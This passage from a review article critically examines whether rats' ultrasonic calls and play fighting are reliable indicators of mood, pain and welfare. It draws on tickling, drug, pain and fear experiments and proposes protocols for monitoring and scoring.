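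Some rats make few calls under the standard method, and Bombail and colleagues suspected that frequent pinning was the reason. They tested this in a registered report, in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and methods before data collection. They assigned 128 young Wistar rats, half female, to playful handling with no pins, one pin or four pins, or to a control group in which the handler rested a motionless hand against the arena wall. Each rat had six daily sessions of 30 seconds.

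Rats averaged 170 calls a minute with one pin, 147 with none, 146 with four and 79 with the motionless hand. Females called more than males, at 155 a minute against 116. The abstract's statement that all forms of handling increased calls holds for the two sexes combined and for males, but not for females. Females that got four pins did not call significantly more than females that got only the motionless hand. In males, the number of pins made no significant difference.

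The team had also predicted that rats would differ less from each other with fewer pins, but the spread between rats was similar in all groups. Individual rats varied more from day to day with no pins than with four.

The paper concludes that females prefer tickling with little pinning, but this is an inference from the calls, since none of the rats had a choice. The conclusion that tickling puts rats in a good state is also an inference from the calls, which the researchers took as their measure of a good state from the start.

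The other, independent measures did not support the calls. Handling had no effect on how long rats spent in the open arms of a raised maze, which anxious rats avoid, how they explored an open arena, or how much stress hormone was in their droppings. Four of 12 immune signals differed between groups, but not in the pattern the team had predicted. The calls may have been misleading, or the rats may have enjoyed their half-minute a day, but three minutes over a week did little for their mood. The second explanation seems more likely given the results of the affective bias test, and it is a reason not to treat a high call count during tickling as a measure of mood.

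Much of the calling had little to do with the handling. In the minute before each session, when the rat was alone in the arena, females called about 125 times and males about 72 times, regardless of which treatment they were about to get. Rats that called a lot during that minute also tended to call a lot during the session. A raw count of calls during the session therefore combines the response to tickling with how much the rat calls in the arena anyway.

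The team had planned to count calls by hand but switched to DeepSqueak. On 64 recordings that people also counted, its counts differed from theirs by about 4 calls on average, with a spread of about 16. That is accurate enough for group averages but less so for one rat's session. A single male handler did all the tickling and necessarily knew which treatment each rat was getting.

### When calls and pleasure come apart

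Rats also give 50 kHz calls in aggressive encounters, as Banjac, Elersič and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential effects of amphetamine on ultrasonic vocalizations and locomotor activity*. Sorting the calls by type only partly solves this problem. Frequency-modulated calls, particularly trills, are commonly thought to express pleasure, while flat calls are thought mostly to help rats keep in touch. But trills sometimes occur in unpleasant situations too, and Bombail and colleagues cite work by Burke and others in which flat calls were the type most closely tied to what the experimenter's hand was doing during tickling. It also matters which rat is calling, since a fight may be pleasant for the winner. Hinchcliffe and colleagues propose using the affective bias test on calls from fights, mating and play, which would be more informative than sorting the calls into finer types.

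Banjac and colleagues gave male rats amphetamine or morphine and counted calls from 10 to 20 minutes after the injection. Amphetamine increased calling and made trills far more likely. But when the rats could later move freely between the compartment where they had received amphetamine and the one where they had received salt water, they showed no preference for the amphetamine compartment. Banjac and colleagues doubt that the drug made the rats call without making them like it, because other laboratories have found that rats do prefer the amphetamine compartment at the same dose. They suspect that their 20-minute training sessions were too short, or that the large middle compartment distracted the rats.

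The rats' calls are poor evidence that they enjoyed the amphetamine, because it directly raises dopamine, the chemical that starts 50 kHz calls. The same problem applies to any drug that acts on the chemistry that triggers the calls. Morphine, which many people find pleasant, did not increase calling, even though it did not slow the rats down. But it also produced no reliable place preference, so it is unclear whether the rats liked that dose.

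A rat can also be quiet while enjoying itself. Banjac and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats played hide-and-seek with people and called less while hiding, when noise would have given them away. Frequent calling during tickling is fairly good evidence that a rat likes it, but a rat may call infrequently for many reasons.

One of those causes is that some rats are quieter than others. Kõiv, Tiitsaar and colleagues (2021), in *Extracellular Dopamine Levels in Nucleus Accumbens after Chronic Stress in Rats*, tickled young males daily for two weeks and grouped them by how much they called on the last three days. They had found earlier that such differences last into adulthood. In Bombail and colleagues' experiment, consistent differences between rats made up roughly 60% of the variation left after allowing for treatment, sex and day. The next table converts the counts from three experiments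 to calls per minute of tickling or other handling.

| Experiment | Rats and handling | 50 kHz calls per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Rygula and colleagues | Males, noisier half, tickled | 120 |
| | Males, quieter half, tickled | 10 |
| | Males, held but not tickled | 0 |
| Bombail and colleagues | Both sexes, handling with one pin | 170 |
| | Both sexes, motionless hand | 79 |
| Kõiv and colleagues | Males living alone, noisier half, tickled | 268 |
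| | Males living alone, quieter half, tickled | 159 |

The rats that Kõiv and colleagues classed as quiet called more than those Rygula and colleagues classed as noisy. The experiments differed in the rats' age, housing and handling, and in how calls were counted, so no fixed number of calls can separate happy rats from unhappy ones.

A lasting tendency to call little might itself indicate something about mood. Kõiv and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments with weeks of mild stressors, low callers drank less sugar water than high callers and gave up sooner when forced to swim. In the 2021 experiment, undisturbed low callers had about twice as much dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as undisturbed high callers, the opposite of what one would expect if more dopamine always meant more calls. Three weeks of stressors cut the low callers' level by about two-thirds and, if anything,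 raised the high callers' level. These figures are rough because each group had only six to eight rats. They suggest that a low count may identify a rat that copes badly with stress, but they don't show that the rat feels bad today.

Bigelow, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Rearing in a Shelved Environment Chronically Modifies Offspring Behaviour and Physiology*, recorded pairs of young rats in their home cages. Rats from furnished, "enriched" cages gave fewer frequency-modulated calls than those from standard cages. If enrichment makes rats happier, this looks like a more direct contradiction of the idea that these calls indicate positive mood.

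However, the enrichment was a shelf where the mother could retreat from her pups, and it ended at weaning, when all the young rats moved to standard cages. The rats from cages with a shelf also weighed less, had more stress hormone in their hair and spent less time in the open arms of the raised maze. The calls were therefore consistent with several other signs that these rats were worse off, perhaps because their mothers had spent less time with them. Still, the experiment is weak evidence either way, because the result for calls was marginal (p = 0.049) and was the only significant difference among five counts. If the counts were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by chance 23% of the time.

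### Does low calling mean low mood?

Breeders have produced rat strains that resemble depressed people in some respects, for example by giving up quickly when forced to swim. If making fewer 50 kHz calls meant low mood, these rats should make fewer of them than ordinary rats do. Two recent experiments with such strains had opposite results.

Kai, Parada Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat*, tickled young male rats daily for six weeks. The depression-prone Flinders rats called more than both comparison strains. The three strains called about equally in groups that got only a light touch on the back, so the Flinders rats were responding to the tickling, not just noisier in general.

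The researchers had expected the strain's depressive traits to show in its calls. They concluded that Flinders rats are unusually sensitive to reward and are a poor model of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure typical of depression. That could be true, since earlier tests of anhedonia in these rats had mixed results. But the experiment did little to test whether the calls measure mood, because fewer calls would have counted as a sign of depression, and more calls counted as a sign that the rats lacked one of its symptoms.

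Housing offers another explanation. All the rats lived alone from weaning, and Kai and colleagues suggest that this may have been stressful and raised calling in the more sensitive strain. A lonely rat might call more during tickling because the rest of its day is so poor, just as a hungry rat eats more eagerly. The calls would then show that the rat enjoyed the tickling, but a researcher who took them as a sign of good general mood would conclude the opposite of the truth.

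Banjac and colleagues compared Wistar Kyoto rats, another strain used as a model of depression, with ordinary Wistars. The Wistar Kyoto rats called less after a harmless injection of salt water and after either drug. They also drank less sugar water, the standard sign of anhedonia. Their low calling could reflect low mood, but they also moved less in every condition, so they might be generally subdued and do less of everything. Reduced movement doesn't fully explain the low calling, because the first dose of amphetamine made these rats run around more without making them call more. The researchers note that novelty may have kept them quiet that time. They recommend the calls as an additional measure of anhedonia, but warn against interpreting few calls as a less positive state.

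Both experiments used males, but they differed in what prompted the calls. They show that we can't tell which strain is happier from a difference in their calling, though mood and calling could still be linked within a strain.

### How touch leads to calls

Tickling involves so much movement that it is hard to tell which sensation prompts the calls. *Dorsal column pathway is involved in tactile reward-induced affective 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations* (Shimoju, 2025) used rhythmic stroking instead. The experimenter holds the rat by the skin of its back and strokes its belly a little more than once a second for 30 seconds. The rat stays relaxed and in one position, so touch is the main thing that changes.

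Shimoju cut the dorsal columns, the spinal cord tracts that carry fine touch to the brain, in eight male rats and gave another eight a sham operation. Cutting the tracts reduced the number of calls during and after stroking. Frequency-modulated calls of the types Shimoju considers most pleasurable fell from about 39 to 19 in the half-minute after stroking, while flat calls did not change significantly. The rats with cut tracts also took 10.8 seconds to approach the hand, up from 2.7 before the operation. Their hind feet sometimes slipped, but they walked about as much as before.

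Fine touch therefore seems to drive much of the response, so nerve damage or a drug that numbs the skin could reduce calling in a rat whose mood has not changed. Such a rat might well find the stroking less pleasant, but the cause would be in its skin or spinal cord.

The dorsal columns send signals toward the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. In a second experiment by the same researcher, *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*, ten male rats received a drug that temporarily silences the part of the thalamus that handles touch from the body. Afterward they took an average of 28 seconds, in a test capped at 30, to approach the hand that had stroked them, compared with 1.4 seconds before. But they still called often during stroking, about 90 times in 30 seconds compared with 69 before the drug. Calls also rose after an injection of salt water,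 from 75 to 88, so the drug itself probably did not cause the increase.

Shimoju concludes that the block left the rats' positive emotion intact and impaired their pursuit of the reward. This assumes that the calls measure the emotion. Shimoju points out that touch signals can also reach the periaqueductal gray and other parts of the brainstem without passing through this part of the thalamus. The calls might be a fairly automatic response to stroking, which could continue even if the rat no longer enjoyed it. The failure to approach is ambiguous too. The rats walked and reared normally but explored less, and they may have had trouble attending to the hand or directing themselves toward it. Running the affective bias test with the thalamus silenced during the stroking sessions would help separate these explanations, provided the rats could still feel the digging material.

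Calling and seeking can also decline together. Hayashi and colleagues silenced neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Rats that had learned to like tickling then called less, spent less time with the hand and lost their preference for the room where it happened. Some stood up to ask for tickling and then resisted it. Blocking the oxytocin receptors in the same area had similar effects. So calls and approach will usually agree. When they disagree, the thalamus experiment is a reason to check for a problem with sensation or attention before drawing conclusions about mood.

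### A protocol, and the strongest claim it supports

The following protocol combines parts of these experiments. Its main addition is that every rat is tested with both the motionless hand and the tickling hand, so each rat serves as its own control.

1. Keep the rats in stable pairs. Let each pair explore the arena twice for five minutes on one day, and each rat alone twice for five minutes on the next.
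2. Use one handler, the same hours of the rats' active (dark) period, and a microphone at a fixed height. Screen the other cages from the sound, and keep tested rats away from the rest for about two hours. Bombail and colleagues found that control rats otherwise call more and more over time.
3. In each session, record the rat alone for a minute, then with a motionless hand for 30 seconds, then during 30 seconds of playful handling. Include one pin of two to four seconds about halfway through, and let the rat right itself.
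4. Repeat this daily. Treat the first five days as training, because calling in females was still rising on day 5, and average the next three sessions as the rat's baseline.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the treatments check a sample of the calls by hand. Subtract the rate with the motionless hand from the rate during handling, and report flat and frequency-modulated calls separately.
6. After the change of interest, such as a new cage or an illness, repeat the sessions. On the same days, test untreated rats of the same strain, sex and age, since young rats call more than adults and a decline may just mean that they have grown up.
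7. Record how quickly each rat approaches the hand, how much it moves and whether it responds normally to touch. Stop tickling any rat that keeps fleeing, freezes or gives 22 kHz calls.

A rat probably enjoyed the session if it called much more during handling than with the motionless hand and came back for more. Among adolescent or young adult rats under similar conditions, those that called more often probably enjoyed it more. Researchers can be most confident of this in male Lister Hooded rats, the group in which Hinchcliffe and colleagues tested it.

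A claim about mood requires repeated tickling sessions. Suppose the treated rats make far fewer calls than they did at baseline, while the untreated rats' calls hold steady, and the treated rats still move and feel touch normally. The researcher can then conclude at most that the treated rats find tickling less rewarding than before. Low mood would explain that, but so would a better life in the home cage that leaves them less eager to play. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher needs a measure that doesn't depend on how much the rat wants to be tickled.

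## Interpreting 22 kHz calls and silence

Rats give 22 kHz calls when they meet a predator, lose a fight or get a shock, and rats unused to people may give them when someone touches them. In six of the studies that Venkatraman and colleagues reviewed, rats that met a cat or smelled ferret bedding spent about 20–60% of the time calling, compared with about 10% otherwise. Males also give long 22 kHz calls after ejaculating, so the calls do not always mean something is wrong.

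The meaning of a 22 kHz call depends partly on its length, and researchers usually separate long calls from short ones at 300 milliseconds. The evidence about threat mostly concerns long calls, while calm rats often give short ones.

### Anxiety, alarm or a side effect of breathing

Researchers disagree about why rats make 22 kHz calls. The calls may express anxiety, warn other rats, or be a side effect of breathing out hard through a nearly closed larynx.

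Brudzynski argues that 22 kHz calls indicate anxiety because the same acetylcholine pathway starts both the anxious state and the calls. Brudzynski also reports that many anti-anxiety drugs reduce the calls of pups separated from their mothers. However, the drugs could do this by sedating the pups, and the finding is only indirect evidence about adults because pups' separation calls are higher and more variable in pitch than adults' 22 kHz calls.

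Fear and calling tend to occur together in adults. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues gave 46 male Wistar rats ten foot shocks each and measured how much they froze. The 41 rats that gave long 22 kHz calls froze for 6% of the time before the first shock. Afterward, they froze for 48% of the time in ten-second stretches that contained only these calls, and for 40% in silent stretches. The rats therefore showed slightly more fear when calling than when silent, but they were plainly afraid in both cases.

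The argument that 22 kHz calls are alarm signals rests on how other rats react to them. *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* notes that rats give these calls near predators and that other rats become less active when they hear them. Wöhr and Schwarting (2007), in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, found that young rats approached a loudspeaker playing 50 kHz calls but not one playing 22 kHz calls.

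Most of the rats in the shock experiment called while alone in the chamber, so the calls don't require company. This would be unexpected if the calls were purely messages, but they could still be alarms, since a habit that evolved in groups could persist in a solitary rat.

Learning may determine what the calls mean to a listener. A rat that gets a shock hears its own cries while it is in pain, and may learn to associate the sound with pain. Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023), in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, call this possibility auto-conditioning. Their work concerns squeaks that people can hear, but the same process could apply to 22 kHz calls. If so, a laboratory rat that has never been hurt might find an alarm call meaningless.

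The view that the calls are a by-product comes mainly from work on cold. Venkatraman and colleagues describe a reaction in chilled animals, called "laryngeal braking" or the abdominal compression reaction, that increases oxygen use and cardiac output and also produces calls. Brudzynski thinks pups' ultrasonic calls probably first evolved this way. In adult rats given foot shocks, longer calls go with longer exhalations, but any theory would predict that, because rats call while breathing out.

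Two findings count against the idea that the sound is merely automatic. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, chilled Sprague Dawley pups called more, but chilled Wistar pups did not. When researchers silenced or destroyed the brainstem neurons involved in calling in mice, the mice stopped calling but kept breathing. The three readings are also compatible, since a noise that began as a side effect could later have become useful as a warning. For someone monitoring a cage, the possibility that calls are a by-product is mainly a reason to check the temperature and the animals' breathing before concluding that they are afraid.

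### High-pitched calls from frightened rats

After several shocks, 32 of the 46 rats in Olszyński and colleagues' experiment also began giving long, nearly flat calls at about 44 kHz, well inside the usual range for 50 kHz calls. These calls made up about 1% of all calls after the first shock and 19% after the ninth. The numbers varied greatly between rats, and in three of them 44 kHz calls made up more than 95% of the calls in at least one interval between shocks.

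Each shock lasted one second at 1 milliamp and either followed a warning tone or came at the end of a warning light. Rats that went through the same procedure without shocks almost never gave 44 kHz calls. In one set of experiments, four of their 4,126 calls were 44 kHz calls, and in another, none were.

The 44 kHz call is an exception to the rule that high pitch means a good state. In one interval, 263 of one rat's 265 calls were of this type. A program that counted every call above 32 kHz as a 50 kHz call would have wrongly classified this rat as being in a good state. Adding call length to the rule fixes most of the problem. Olszyński and colleagues defined a 44 kHz call as one above 32 kHz that lasts more than 150 milliseconds. When they checked the results by eye, they found that this rule had misclassified only 308 of 140,149 calls.

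It is less clear whether these are a new type of call. In *Rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, a clustering program separated them from other calls by pitch and length. A reviewer whose comments appear with an earlier version of the paper objected that this was circular, because the researchers had used pitch and length to define the calls. The reviewer preferred to say that aversive calls sometimes rise above their usual pitch.

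The physics of the larynx may support the reviewer's view. In 14 rats that clearly switched from one kind of call to the other, the pitch rose by a factor of about 1.5. In the whistle formula given earlier, a jump from *n* = 2 to *n* = 3 raises the pitch by a factor of 1.5 even if the air speed stays the same. The larynx might therefore produce the higher call without a new command from the brain, although the experiment did not test this.

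Olszyński and colleagues propose that repeated shocks increased the rats' arousal without changing the valence of their state. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the 44 kHz calls, since they stayed loud while the 22 kHz calls grew quieter. Other rats' heart rates fell when they heard recordings of 44 kHz or 22 kHz calls and rose when they heard 50 kHz calls. All the rats were male, so it is unknown how often females make 44 kHz calls.

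### Why silence is not evidence of comfort

If 22 kHz calls reliably signaled distress, rats in pain should make many of them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats*, tested this with five ways of causing pain. They injected bee venom, formalin or an inflammatory mixture into a paw, injected acetic acid into the belly, or cut two nerves in the leg. Each group had eight males, and each rat was alone during its 30-minute recording. Some recordings began right after the injection, and others took place up to 30 days after the nerve injury.

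Rats in pain gave fewer calls of both kinds than eight untreated rats. The main exception was that 50 kHz calling was close to normal 30 days after nerve injury. Numbing the paw with lidocaine before the injection prevented the decline. Gabapentin and amitriptyline, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, restored calling in the rats with nerve injuries. None of the three drugs changed calling in healthy rats, so pain probably caused the decline.

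The 22 kHz calls that declined were nearly all short. Healthy rats made these short calls freely, whether alone or with a companion. Yu and colleagues conclude that short 22 kHz calls should not count as signs of distress. In their drug tests, relieving a rat's pain increased these calls, so reading them as distress could be misleading.

Some of these sounds may not have been calls. Yu and colleagues used an automatic detector at its default settings and do not describe checking its output by hand. Healthy rats produced the most detections in the first five minutes, when a rat in an unfamiliar box is likely to be exploring. If the detector picked up some movement noise, rats in pain would have seemed to call less simply because they kept still.

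The long calls are more informative here. Of the 56 rats in pain that Yu and colleagues recorded alone, only five gave any long 22 kHz calls in half an hour. None of the eight untreated rats did. Suppose a keeper thinks a rat is equally likely to be in pain or free of it, and then records it for half an hour without hearing a long call. The probability that it is in pain becomes:

*P*(pain | no long call) = (0.5 × 51/56) / (0.5 × 51/56 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.48

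The silent recording lowers the keeper's estimate of the chance that the rat is in pain only from 50% to 48%. Even this small drop assumes that a rat without pain never gives a long call, which is the assumption that makes silence most reassuring. Frightened rats can be silent too. Five of the 46 rats that Olszyński and colleagues shocked ten times gave no long 22 kHz calls.

Other pain experiments have had different results. Yu and colleagues cite some studies in which formalin injection increased 22 kHz calls and others in which it did not change them. The difference may depend partly on whether anyone touches the rat. Rats with arthritis or nerve damage often call when an experimenter presses the sore area, but may stay quiet when left alone. This is a particular problem for cage monitoring, which is done without touching the rats.

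Yu and colleagues also cite a proposal by Brudzynski that rats in acute pain stop calling because they are so anxious. If that is right, moderate anxiety would increase calling and severe anxiety would suppress it. A decline in 22 kHz calls could then mean that a rat was recovering or getting worse.

### How the stressor, age, sex and strain affect calling

Few of the studies that Venkatraman and colleagues reviewed compared ages, sexes or strains directly. The results for different stressors are the most useful for judging mood. In all four studies that exposed rats to weeks of varied stressors, such as wet bedding, loud noise and tilted cages, 22 kHz calls increased and 50 kHz calls decreased. Longer periods of social defeat also increased aversive calls and reduced 50 kHz calls. But calls in response to a predator faded with repeated exposure, so a rat that has gone quiet may only have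 become used to the predator's smell.

The review also states that every foot-shock study found a decrease in aversive calls. This conflicts with Olszyński and colleagues' experiment, in which rats typically began making long 22 kHz calls after the first shock. The statement may refer to a decline as the shocks continue, since these calls peaked after the third shock in that experiment.

Pups' calls in response to stress usually peak at 6 to 10 days of age and fall to almost nothing by weaning at about three weeks, so a litter may be quiet simply because of its age. Six studies found no difference between the sexes and five found some difference, including three in which stressed females called more than stressed males. Strain can also change the result. After a social defeat, Sprague Dawley rats called more than unstressed rats of the same strain, but Wistar rats did not, so researchers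 who tested only Wistars might have wrongly concluded that defeat doesn't distress rats.

### Do the calls change how listeners feel?

A burst of 22 kHz calls from one rat would affect the whole cage if the calls lowered its cage mates' mood. Saito, Yuki and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive bias in rats evoked by ultrasonic vocalizations suggests emotional contagion*, tested this with a two-lever judgment bias test, in which one tone signaled sugar water and another signaled a blast of noise. Each of the 12 male rats took the test three times, after 20 minutes of 22 kHz calls, 50 kHz calls or silence.

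After playback of 50 kHz calls, the rats pressed the sugar lever more often than after silence when they heard the middle tone. After 22 kHz calls, they pressed it less often than after silence when they heard the tone closest to the one for noise. *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias*, a study of marmosets, notes that the 50 kHz calls made no clear difference from silence at the tone closest to the one for noise, and the 22 kHz calls made none at the middle tone.

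Each rat heard each intermediate tone only five times per test, so a few presses could change its score considerably. The analysis may also have overstated how certain the result was. It used 96 degrees of freedom for error, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information for estimating chance variation. A standard analysis of 12 rats tested under three conditions would use 22 when comparing the conditions.

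Bierbaum, Mainzer and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, used recordings from the same team and found no significant effect. They trained female rats to expect a treat at the end of one arm of a maze and a bitter one at the end of another, then measured how fast the rats ran down the arm in between. Eleven rats heard 22 kHz calls and eleven heard 50 kHz calls for ten minutes before each of three daily tests. The two groups ran at similar speeds and behaved similarly in three anxiety tests, during which the calls were still playing.

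The comparison between groups was not sensitive, because rats differ from each other for many reasons besides what they have just heard. With *n* rats in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

For 11 rats per group, this gives 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Bierbaum and colleagues had planned for 24 rats to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Their chance of detecting an effect that size was only about one in four by this simple calculation, which treats each rat's average as one result. Saito and colleagues compared each rat with itself, which removes stable differences between rats and makes a small experiment more sensitive.

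Bierbaum and colleagues had no group that heard silence, so they could have missed an effect that both kinds of calls shared. Their experiment also differed from that of Saito and colleagues in sex, strain, housing and length of playback. It casts doubt on how general the effect is, but it does not show that the earlier finding was wrong.

In *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly rats startled at a sudden loud noise. Frightened rats usually startle more, and rats expecting something pleasant startle less. In two experiments, 50 kHz calls reduced the startle in juvenile and young adult rats of both sexes. The 22 kHz calls did not reliably increase it in either experiment, even after the researchers removed background noise that might have weakened the alarm.

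| | Saito and colleagues | Bierbaum and colleagues | Bartsoen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 12 males, living alone | 22 females, living in groups | 24, then 32, half of them female |
| Comparison | Each rat heard both call types and silence | 11 rats heard each call type, with no silent control | Each rat heard both call types and control conditions |
| Measure | Choice of lever | Running speed in a maze | Size of startle |
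| After 22 kHz calls | More pessimistic at one tone | No difference between groups | No reliable change |
| After 50 kHz calls | More optimistic at one tone | No difference between groups | Smaller startle |

There is now fairly good evidence that 50 kHz calls affect listeners, though listeners could startle less partly because they are attending to the calls. The evidence that 22 kHz calls worsen listeners' mood is weak. One reason may be that the recordings Saito and colleagues made, and Bierbaum and colleagues reused, came from rats that were placed in pairs in a soundproof box but not shocked or shown a predator. The listeners may also have had no experience that would teach them to fear the sound.

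### A rule for monitoring a cage

A burst of long 22 kHz calls from an undisturbed cage is a good reason to check on the animals promptly. Someone should first look at the spectrogram to rule out noise, ignore short 22 kHz calls, and also count any long, flat calls above 32 kHz. Whoever checks the cage should look for wounds, illness, cold and anything new in the room, and find out whether the rats have just mated.

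If the rats have not mated, at least one of them was probably frightened, hurt or otherwise in a bad state during the burst. The burst doesn't identify which rat, or show that its cage mates felt the same. Inferring low mood requires bursts that recur over days or weeks, preferably while 50 kHz calls decline, as they did in the studies of long-term stress.

A lack of 22 kHz calls should not count as evidence that the rats are comfortable, however long the recording. The same applies when a rat that had been calling goes quiet after an injury or operation. The keeper should not reduce its painkillers because it has gone quiet, but should check whether it is eating, moving and using its injured limb normally.

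## Observing and scoring play

A young rat that is hungry, hurt or frightened usually plays less, even if it makes no distress calls. Observers who score play can therefore detect some problems that they would miss by recording calls alone. Scoring play takes only a camera and a patient observer. However, an increase in play is much harder to interpret than a decrease.

### The moves of a play fight

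Rats play mostly by wrestling. One rat attacks by trying to rub its snout against the nape of another's neck. About 90% of playful attacks target the nape, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*. The other rat may ignore the attack, dodge it by running, leaping or swerving away, or turn to face the attacker. A rat that turns can stay on its feet or rotate onto its back. If it lies on its back with the attacker standing over it, observers count a pin. The rats then often swap roles, and the pinned rat attacks the other's nape.

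A pinned rat has not necessarily lost a play fight. *Partner Choice and Context‐Dependent Sex Differences in Rat Rough‐and‐Tumble Play* explains that rolling over keeps the rats in close contact and probably invites the attacker to continue, whereas rats that are less keen to play tend to dodge. Turn-taking seems to matter to the rats, since Ham and Pellis (2025) found in *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* that young males preferred partners that took turns more.

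Rats start to play-fight at about 15 days old, play most at around 35 days, and play much less by sexual maturity, as Liu, Ilčíková and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*. A rat scored at five weeks and again at nine will usually seem to have lost interest in play, however good its life is. Mice need a different scoring scheme. Held and Špinka (2011) point out in *Animal play and animal welfare* that mice run and jump a lot in play but seldom play-fight, so an observer who counted only pins would conclude that healthy young mice hardly play.

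Serious fights contain some of the same moves as play. *A Benchmark Dataset for Rat Social and Aggressive Behavior Classification* divides aggression between a resident rat and an intruder into chasing, clinching, sideways threats, biting, standing upright, holding the other rat down and freezing. Holding an intruder down can look just like a pin in a still image, but in a real fight rats bite mainly at the rump and flanks, and they don't take turns on top. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Early-age social play influences rat cognition*, play can also include bites, but cooperation and frequent role reversals distinguish it from fighting. Play fights can turn into real ones, and rats also use them to assert dominance, so the distinction is not always clear.

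### Turning a video into scores

The scheme below follows *Chronic exposure to ∆ 9-tetrahydrocannabinol in adolescence decreases social play behaviours* for attacks and defense, and adds two measures based on pins. The last column shows an imaginary rat's scores from a 10-minute recording.

| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nape attacks | Snout touches the partner's nape or is heading for it, including attacks the partner dodges | 30 attacks, or 3.0 per minute |
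| Defense | Share of attacks received that the rat dodges or turns to face | 32 of 40, or 80% |
| Rolling over | Share of defended attacks in which the rat rolls onto its back | 24 of 32, or 75% |
| Pins | One rat on its back with the other standing over it | 9 delivered and 15 received, or 0.9 and 1.5 per minute |
| Balance | (delivered − received) / (delivered + received) | (9 − 15) / 24 = −0.25 |

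Defense is scored as a percentage of attacks because a rat can only defend itself if another rat attacks. If its partner falls ill and attacks half as often, the rat will defend itself less often too, but the percentage may not change. Liu and colleagues' balance score runs from −1 for a rat that only gets pinned to 1 for a rat that only pins others.

Short recordings give unreliable rates because they capture few pins. If pins occurred independently, a count of *N* pins would have a standard error of about √*N*, so a count of 4 would be uncertain by about half and a count of 100 by about a tenth. Pins come in bursts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

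Play also spreads between rats. Held and Špinka cite experiments in which rats played more with more playful partners, so two rats in a pair don't provide two independent results. The researcher should analyze the pair as one unit, or give every tested rat a similar healthy partner.

Trained observers can agree closely on these counts. In *Effects of Maternal Deprivation and Complex Housing on Rat Social Behavior*, two observers who did not know the rats' treatments had intraclass correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. *Conspecific interactions predict social transmission of fear in female rats* reports an ordinary correlation of 0.97 between observers, which is weaker evidence of agreement. If one observer counts 5, 10 and 15 pins in three videos and another counts 10, 20 and 30, their ordinary correlation is 1, even though the second counts twice as many. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement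 would be below 1.

Scoring by eye is slow. Ham and Pellis had to watch each 20-minute video of a group of six rats six times, following a different rat each time. Software now does part of this work, but it has difficulty tracking rats as they wrestle because they hide parts of each other's bodies. In *Mapping the landscape of social behavior*, Klibaite, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tracks posture and touch in three dimensions and identifies which limb belongs to which rat. They used it to collect more than 110 million poses.

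A cheaper approach, which the benchmark dataset uses, tracks points on two rats' bodies with a single overhead camera and feeds their positions and movements to a program that classifies the behavior. Such programs can measure chasing, distance and contact for hours. A program trained only on encounters with intruders has a label for holding another rat down but none for a playful pin, so researchers should check its output on playing juveniles before trusting it.

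### Why a playing rat is probably doing well

Play is among the first things animals give up when conditions get worse. Held and Špinka report that 24 hours without food cut the number of pins in young rats to about a third, and that the smell of a cat, bright light or a lack of shelter also reduced play. Play dropped 17-fold in a colony of rhesus monkeys during a 22-day food shortage, and lambs played less for at least three days after castration. The usual explanation is that play takes time and energy and brings few immediate benefits, so an animal plays when it has nothing more urgent to do.

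This explains why a lack of play is a warning, but a rat could play simply because nothing is wrong. Choice experiments provide evidence that rats find play rewarding. In one that Held and Špinka describe, rats in a T-shaped maze preferred the arm that led to a playful companion over the arm that led to a friendly companion drugged to prevent it from playing. They learned which arm to choose as quickly as other rats learned which arm led to food. In another experiment, rats met a playful partner in a chamber they had initially disliked, and a partner drugged to prevent play in the chamber they had preferred. They came to spend much more time in the chamber where they had met the playful partner.

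The chemistry of play suggests that rats enjoy it rather than merely seek it. Morphine increases play, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduces it. Opioids acting in the nucleus accumbens also make rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues more after tasting sugar, and researchers interpret these movements as signs of pleasure. Nearly all this evidence concerns social play in rats, so it may not apply to a mouse running and jumping alone.

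Few experiments have tested whether animals that are already comfortable play more when their lives improve further. Hammond (2022), in *Methods of inducing and assessing positive experiences in juvenile male Wistar rats*, gave young rats daily sessions of either playful handling or recorded 50 kHz calls. After five days, both groups played more in their home cages than control rats, but only in the period before the daily session. Hammond suggests that the rats may have been looking forward to it. Such anticipation would be a good sign, but it is closer to an emotion than to a lasting mood. The rats that heard 50 kHz calls also played together more during the recordings than rats that heard control sounds.

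### When poor conditions increase play

Play can increase when life gets worse. Kittens separated from their mother play more, and the less care a mother cat gives, the more her litter plays. Held and Špinka cite similar findings for rat pups whose mothers are underfed or pregnant again. Young animals that will soon have to fend for themselves may benefit from practicing while they still have food and siblings. Damage to parts of the olfactory system also makes rats play more, presumably because it disrupts the circuits that normally limit play.

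Animals also make up for lost play, which is called a rebound. Piglets from barren pens played more than piglets from enriched pens when both got access to a new area, and calves gallop and buck more after confinement. The rebound seems to be specific to play. When young rats could see, smell and touch a companion through a wire mesh but couldn't wrestle, they still played more after experimenters removed the mesh.

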